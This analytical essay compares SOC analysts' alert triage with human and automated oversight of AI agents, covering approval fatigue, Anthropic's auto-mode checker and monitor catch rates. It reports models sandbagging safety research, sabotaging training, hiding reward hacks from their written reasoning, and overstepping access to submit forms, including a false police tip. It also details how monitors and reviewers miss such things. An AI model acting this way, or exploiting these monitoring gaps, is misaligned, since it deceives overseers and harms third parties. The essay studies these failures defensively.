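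*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this argument to security work, where newcomers traditionally learn by doing entry-level tasks that AI can now perform. Harmless cases are part of that training, because they teach analysts what is normal in their organization. The analysts at the university SOC, for instance, could recognize students' Cloudflare tunnels as normal when the AI agent could not. New analysts who see only the cases an agent has flagged will find it harder to learn this.

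There is little direct evidence that SOC analysts are losing skills, but one result from the phishing trial suggests that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year of experience found a larger share of the malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono thinks this is probably because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. If so, senior analysts may already have lost some of this skill. However, the trial did not follow anyone over time, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better study would test the same analysts before and after their SOC hands routine triage to an agent.

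Many people in the field expect automation to make analysts' work better. According to a SANS blog post, their roles will widen, with people making critical decisions, approving high-stakes actions and doing deep investigations. Some analysts say this is already happening. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 security professionals about machine-learning tools, and one wrote that the team now spends "more time hunting threats". Another said colleagues had stopped burning out every week. Automation might also preserve skills by keeping experienced people in the job, since respondents to Crowley's survey named meaningful work as the most effective way to retain staff.

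This reply is convincing only if SOCs use the time for harder work and give newcomers another way to learn. St. Luke's could use the 200 hours a month it saves for threat hunting or to reduce its team, and Microsoft's figure does not show which. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 57% of respondents had received no formal training in AI. The survey recruited mainly through LinkedIn and recorded opinions, so it cannot show whether analysts who moved to harder cases became better at them.

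Audits could provide some of the missing practice. Each week, a trainee could judge a few dozen closed cases, including some planted attacks, without seeing the agent's verdicts, and then compare the answers with an expert's. The SOC would learn how often the agent and the trainee each make mistakes.

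## How people review AI agents in practice

Most data on how people review AI agents comes from software development, because agents are still rare in other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. The developer can check its work by approving a plan before it starts, approving single actions along the way, or reading the finished code.

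### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user approves or refuses its next action. If a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, the agent may propose a command that deletes a folder. The prompt shows the command, and the developer decides whether to run it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed such prompts by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

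That article, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. Like any agreement rate, it can't establish that alone, because most commands are harmless. The 39% doesn't prove that people examine plans for danger either, since a user may reject a plan because they wanted a different design.

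Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. These numbers measure how often commands run without anyone seeing them first, but not how often that leads to harm.

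### A planted dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic checker, a language model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The checker blocked 89% of the commands. The published counts imply the following overlap.

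| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having the testers review commands as well as the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, while we would expect about 16 if the testers and the checker made their mistakes independently.

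Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the commands appeared, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The experiment measured how often testers caught dangerous commands, but Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless ones. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, a catch rate of 5% late in a session would mean they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones by then.

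The testers also had nothing to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects but in a test environment. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the checker, which it calls auto mode, the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 14. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, although the agent can also ask the user directly.

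An earlier test of the checker used 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at Anthropic. The checker missed 17% of them, or about nine (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). In each case an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the checker would, at these rates, needlessly block about five actions for every dangerous one it stopped. Needless blocks do little harm when the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

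In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's shared history. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. When Anthropic's engineers included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, the checker did worse on their test set.

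Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

None of this shows that the checker is better than a careful person. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But the planted commands suggest that few people are that careful after an hour of routine prompts.

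### How habits change with experience

Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that this share rises with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, puts interruptions at 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions and about 9% for more experienced users.

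Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. That may be a sensible use of attention, but stepping in works only if the user is watching and the mistake can still be undone.

Other explanations are possible. When an agent doesn't have to stop for approval, each turn may last longer and give the user more to interrupt. People who disliked the tool may have left before they became experienced. Those who stayed may have had good early sessions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says strongly shape later use.

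The data record how often users interrupt the agent, but not whether it was making a mistake. A user who stops the agent to mention a forgotten requirement counts the same as one who stops it from deleting a folder. A rise from 5% to 9% therefore shows that experienced users are still involved, but not that they catch more errors.

### How developers say they check an agent's work

Usage logs can't show what people look at before they approve something. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. All had professional experience with coding agents, and 12 used them daily. The researchers worked at Microsoft and recruited 12 of the 17 developers there, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality.

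Developers did much of the work before the agent wrote any code. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and drafted plans with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces, so that each change would affect only a few files and could be tested separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a whole project, because it would make one technical decision and then a conflicting one hours later.

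The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent midway seldom worked, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Developers did most of their checking at the end. They read the changed lines, ran tests and asked for corrections, then reviewed the code again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else too. How carefully they checked depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

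Nobody could keep scrutinizing everything fully, and the researchers identified four shortcuts. One was to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One developer read the plan and looked at the result, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Users often reject plans in Claude Code, which suggests that many people concentrate their attention on the plan. A plan is easier to correct than a thousand lines of code, but the agent may not follow the plan it was given.

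Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which makes sense if the tests cover everything that matters. One participant said that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as a black box and never read it. But tests check only what someone thought to include. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agent-written fixes that passed their tests but did not work properly. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

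A third shortcut was to skim summaries, lists of functions or diagrams that the agent had drawn. These can quickly reveal a missing component, but they are less likely to reveal a small mistake inside a component. The agent's diagrams may also repeat its misunderstandings.

Finally, developers trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", the developer said, but admitted they were no judge of Go. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. This check is useful only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

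These are accounts of what developers remember doing. The researchers did not watch them work or count the errors they caught, so the study can't show which shortcuts are dangerous and which save time with little harm. The participants were also heavy users at well-resourced companies, and the researchers expect that less experienced people would find oversight harder. In mid-2025, most participants gave agents small, quick tasks that needed less watching. Anthropic now promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, so developers may now monitor agents differently.

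### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Fatigue and unfamiliar code make review harder on a given day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing also makes people worse at it over time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They base this on other people's research and ran no new experiment.

An AI agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a plan with many steps and judge whether each proposed action is safe, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgments. They also do less of the work themselves and so lose the skill to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation.

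Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward agents for producing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review even less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than whether an action was right.

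Their evidence supports some steps better than others. They cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and others in which people preferred flattering models. They also cite an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from overseeing an agent, and reduced connectivity during a task does not prove a lasting loss of skill. For coding agents, they rely largely on developers' own reports and on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both papers, so they are not independent.

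The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is more direct evidence of decline, but it happened within a single session. A person who has stopped reading prompts may recover after a break, but someone who no longer understands the code needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that spent months following people who oversee agents and measured whether they caught fewer errors by the end.

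The strongest objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The change in how experienced users supervise Claude Code could be an example. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than authorizing a series of actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point explains why adapting may be difficult, but not why it should be impossible. The second is stronger, because a developer who has learned which mistakes an agent usually makes has to learn again when a new version makes different ones.

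Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the task. Their proposals therefore include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who have no stake in approving the output. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and treating a missed error as a signal that the reviewer needs rest or retraining. This would produce the missing evidence on whether reviewers get worse. They acknowledge that planting errors is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge staff.

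### What AI companies noticed, and when

The companies that build these models also have to review their agents' actions, and they run far more agents than any one developer does. Several disclosures in late 2026 showed how long problems could go unnoticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and disclosed those cases on July 30. The search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. Staff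 came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and Anthropic designed the search after learning about those cases.

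A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data restricted to people with a token or a paid account. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

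ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the authorities and Anthropic confirmed that a model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip was dated July 18, and the police said it was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

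Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Its reports show what reviewers eventually found and roughly how long that took, but they don't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many similar actions remain undiscovered.

On October 20, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

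Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. They gave an expert judgment of that report and did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

OpenAI described a different kind of problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on November 4. Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior. In OpenAI's tests on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the task description presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the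 work as research to make AI more capable.

A reviewer could hardly detect that gap from a single task, because the model would leave most items of each kind unfinished. Even with independent items and a correct grade for every one, a reviewer would need about 490 items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

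## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

A finding from SOCs should carry over to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, only if its cause is also present when people oversee these models. The causes differ from one finding to the next. The people who oversee frontier AI now also have to consider whether a model is deliberately performing below its ability, which a SOC analyst never has to consider about a detector, though they may suspect that it is wrong.

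### Limited time

SOC analysts run short of time because a network produces far more events than they can examine, and almost none of the events are attacks. Companies that run AI agents have the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI automatically monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. Reviewing 20 million runs at one minute each would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work.

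Yet the monitor raised relatively few alerts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, whereas one tool in Illinois raised about 25,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. No conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

Because the queue is so short, most of the risk lies in the runs the monitor doesn't flag. It flagged at most one run in 20,000, and nobody knows how many of the rest were bad. OpenAI says the monitor caught every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they hadn't. That is reassuring about misbehavior employees can see, but it is weak evidence about misbehavior they would miss. Random audits would be a slow way to measure what the monitor misses. If one unflagged run in 100,000 were seriously wrong, OpenAI's staff would have to read about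 300,000 unflagged runs for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

Unlike SOCs, AI companies can limit the pace of the activity they oversee. The Illinois SOC could not control how fast attackers acted, but a developer decides how many agents to run and can make them wait for approval. Human overseers of AI will probably have even less time than SOC analysts, but that shortage is partly the developer's choice.

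### Dismissal after false alarms

Analysts start to dismiss correct warnings when most earlier ones were false and each takes effort to check. This finding carries over fully to permission prompts for coding agents, where nearly all the commands are harmless and judging one properly means working out what it would do. The result is similar too, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

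It should be weaker for alerts from a developer's own monitor, at least while there are only a few a day. A language model that raises an alert can quote the passage that triggered it, and reviewers have time to read that passage, which is far more useful than the generic "malware.binary" label at Target. Many of OpenAI's moderate alerts also came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behavior to test the defenses. These tests let reviewers see real detections regularly, but a reviewer who has seen dozens of staged incidents could easily mistake a real one for another exercise. The innocent explanation is sometimes correct, as in Illinois, where the most persistent "attacker" was the SOC's own scanner.

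Unlike most SOCs, developers also have a motive to dismiss warnings. A company that confirms an alert about its own model may have to delay a release. 3CX was in a similar position when it decided that the alert about its own app was a false positive.

### Deference to reassurance

In the phishing trial, analysts often accepted false clearances. Clearances were usually right and gave analysts little to investigate. As models improve, their reassurances will be right more often and harder to check. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

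A physicist who checked the agent by solving every problem again would spend up to about 50 days for each mistake found. A quicker check is useful only if it gives very strong evidence, because only 1 in 50 answers is wrong. Suppose the physicist's suspicions were as reliable as those of the unaided analysts in the phishing trial. An answer that seemed suspicious would then have about a 5% chance of being wrong, up from 2%, so the physicist would usually still be right to accept it.

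Software reviewers have some protection against false reports that a program works, because people tend to discover the error when they run it. They may never discover the error in a false report that the program is secure or that a safety test found no problems. We should therefore expect people to defer to frontier AI's reassurances more than SOC analysts defer to those of their own tools, especially about safety.

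### Sign-offs without reasons

A click that approves an AI agent's work, like a closed SOC ticket, records a decision but does not necessarily show that anyone checked the work. The approval may be even less reliable than the ticket, because reviewers of frontier models have less chance to develop a feel for what is normal. SOC analysts who decide by feel have often spent months learning what is normal on their network, and those in the field experiment by Moosmann and colleagues were usually right even though they could seldom explain why. New frontier models arrive every few months and may make different mistakes.

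Asking for reasons may help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preferences between proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

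Before the discussions, the preferences of strongly confident researchers matched 59% of the time and those of weakly confident ones 56%, so confidence barely predicted a match. Afterwards, the figures were 68% and 46%. Researchers may have learned which of their judgments deserved confidence by defending their scores to a colleague, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Overall agreement did not rise; it was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. A developer could still learn more from a sign-off if a colleague had questioned the reviewer about it first.

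### Work that is hard to judge

Triage in a SOC usually takes minutes and sometimes ends in a definite answer, such as whether the traffic contained a working database command. An AI agent may work for hours on a problem with no agreed answer. Baig and colleagues had no objective way to score the proposals, so they used researchers' preferences as their standard.

For its test, *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts thus disagreed on roughly a quarter of the cases that one of them had found clearest. They might do better with more time. A commenter on the LessWrong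 post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability

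*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. Before discussion, agreement across all pairs was 53%, which implies 62% accuracy. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, their real accuracy could be lower.

Such reviewers are useful as long as the AI is worse than they are. In August 2026, the best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. But suppose a later model picks the better proposal 90% of the time, and an expert who is right 87% of the time overrules it whenever they disagree. In 1,000 choices, the expert would correct 87 of the model's mistakes and introduce 117 new ones.

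Models have already overtaken experts at some research work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments on a given problem while a separate AI agent writes the code. The human baseline was the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

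Every task in that test produced a score, so Sherburn could compare the model with the experts without being a better researcher than either. Reviewers can assess an AI more capable than they are when they can measure its results. They can't measure the results of safety proposals, so they have to rely on judgment.

### When the overseen system is the source of harm

In a SOC, the attacker is usually a third party and the detector is at worst mistaken, whereas an overseen AI can cause the harm itself. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. OpenAI reported a milder example from a model in real use, in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

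The closest equivalent to a misbehaving AI model in a SOC's work is a dishonest employee, who has legitimate access and knows something about the monitoring. SOCs can catch insiders, and one in Illinois caught someone mining Bitcoin through an internal account. But a dishonest employee works among mostly honest colleagues, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all of which could fail in the same way.

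Deliberate concealment can also make an average catch rate misleading. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in easy cases and 20% in hard ones, and half the cases are easy. If errors occur at random, reviewers will catch 50% of them. But if a model misbehaves only where detection is unlikely, all its misbehavior will be in the hard cases, and reviewers will catch 20% of it.

A model that recognizes planted test cases could behave well on those and badly elsewhere, so the tests would make it look safer than it is. Random audits of finished work are harder to evade, because auditors pick the cases after the model has completed them. The auditors still have to recognize a problem that the model has tried to hide.

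### Evidence that the model writes itself

A SOC analyst who doubts a detector's verdict can often query logs that the detector did not write, but reviewers of AI models often rely on the model's own account, including the reasoning it writes out as it works through a task. How much that reasoning reveals depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, while words related to cheating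 became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start the figures were as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts that it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | 100 | 126 |

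A reviewer tracking how often the model mentioned cheating would have concluded that it was cheating much less, although it was cheating more. In a comparable run after Google corrected the mistake, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Developers can avoid this mistake by keeping such penalties away from the reasoning, but that may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a different penalty, the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behavior during training. In experiments on open models, a model trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

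Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but that when the model was released, nobody knew about this ability because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

Written reasoning is still worth reading, since even at the end of Google's training run the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But reviewers should treat this reasoning as a statement by the system under review and compare it with records that the model cannot edit. A computer can log every command an agent runs and every file it changes, so a reviewer checking whether the agent deleted a folder is in much the same position as a SOC analyst. Logs are less useful for judging whether the agent did its best, because a failed experiment may leave the same log whether the model could not make it work or chose not to.

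### The hopeful case

SOC analysts miss attacks, dismiss correct warnings and approve mistakes, but SOCs can still work tolerably well. At the Illinois SOC, no single reviewer had to be right every time, because an automatic blocker worked alongside the analysts, and users and other channels revealed attacks that network alerts had not.

Gaube and colleagues take a similar layered approach to AI and accept that human oversight cannot address every risk. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, clinicians review the tool's findings, software records diagnoses for later audits, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the tool's performance.

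OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents already resembles a SOC. The monitor sorts alerts by severity, and staff from the safety and security teams investigate the more serious ones. The monitor checks actions after the agents take them, although OpenAI hopes a faster version could check some beforehand.

Developers also have options that SOCs lack. A developer can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and change one detail, which nobody can do with a human attacker. OpenAI used matched tasks in this way and found that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on safety research. A developer that finds a fault can also retrain or withdraw the model.

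Much of what agents do is also reversible. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change when someone notices it a week later. As in a SOC, developers could require human approval only for irreversible actions, such as submitting a form to the police or sending private data outside the company.

### The sceptical case

A remaining objection is that audits, layers and reversals work only if failures are eventually discovered. SOCs learn from breaches because stolen data turns up for sale, customers complain or a server stops working. If a model hides poor work, there may be no such consequences for years. Until then, overseers can't tell from a clean record whether the model is trustworthy or good at concealment.

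Several layers may also miss the same failures. Three layers that each catch 60% of failures let about 6% through if they miss failures independently, but 40% if they all miss the same ones. At an AI company, related models may write the code, write the tests and monitor the result, while the people in charge read a summary from another model.

If models help with safety research, hidden failures could weaken the safeguards, much as an intruder could weaken a SOC's detector by helping to write its next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, warns that a model that selectively sabotages this research could preserve misalignment from one generation of models to the next.

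People may be unable to intervene when the automated layers fail. Mitchell and colleagues note that even simple-sounding questions, such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. They add that groups of agents can fail because one agent withholds information that another needs. On this view, requiring more human sign-offs would mainly increase the number of people who could be blamed for a failure.

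The evidence supports some of this argument. Models do sometimes hide shortcuts and poor work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this in GPT-6 Astra. There is much less evidence that models coordinate to defeat several layers at once or pursue long-term plans. OpenAI's monitor found no coherent scheming in tens of millions of runs, but a monitor that misses hidden poor work might miss hidden plans too.

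The hopeful case is convincing for tasks such as routine coding, where mistakes usually leave evidence outside the model's control and people can reverse them. It is weaker than the sceptical case for safety research, where a wrong conclusion may leave no such evidence and can shape the next model before anyone discovers the error.

### AI as the reviewer

If people lack the time and skill to review frontier AI, other AI systems could do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic checker, for instance, blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers refused. But *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study of language models that look for security flaws in code, reports that AI reviewers can share a weakness with the analysts in the phishing trial.

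The experimenters used pairs of functions, short pieces of a program, in which one version had a flaw and the other had it repaired. They gave the models notes from a code-analysis program, but falsified some of them. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

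| Type of false note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance about flawed code | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| False alarm about repaired code | 67% | 79% | 80% |

False alarms improved the model's verdicts. When a note wrongly said that a check was missing, the model went to the line in question, found the check and cleared the code. But it tended to repeat a note's claim that a check was present and move on.

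The experimenters then tested seven more models, and six of them showed the same asymmetry. False assurances significantly lowered the flaw detection rate of four of the seven, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations.

When asked to check each claim separately, Deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The paper calls the problem "a failure to look". Analysts in the phishing trial may have accepted false clearances for the same reason.

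Simple remedies did not work reliably. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new code the gain was much smaller and not significant. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when that line contradicted the note. Asking the model for a decision before showing it the notes, much like cognitive forcing for people, raised accuracy under false assurances by only five points.

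The best remedy was to check each claim separately, then show the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. In a test on new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%, so it still missed a third of the flaws. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

All 11 configurations used models from Chinese companies, nine had the built-in reasoning mode switched off, and each model received functions in isolation. The strongest models might be harder to mislead. But if AI and human reviewers both tend to accept reassurance, they will miss many of the same errors, so combining them will help less than their separate catch rates suggest.

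Developers can apply the same remedy to AI agents by having a separate model compare each claim in an agent's report with the logs. That would expose an agent that reported running a test it never ran. It would be much less useful against an agent that deliberately chose a test that would find nothing, ran it and reported the result accurately.
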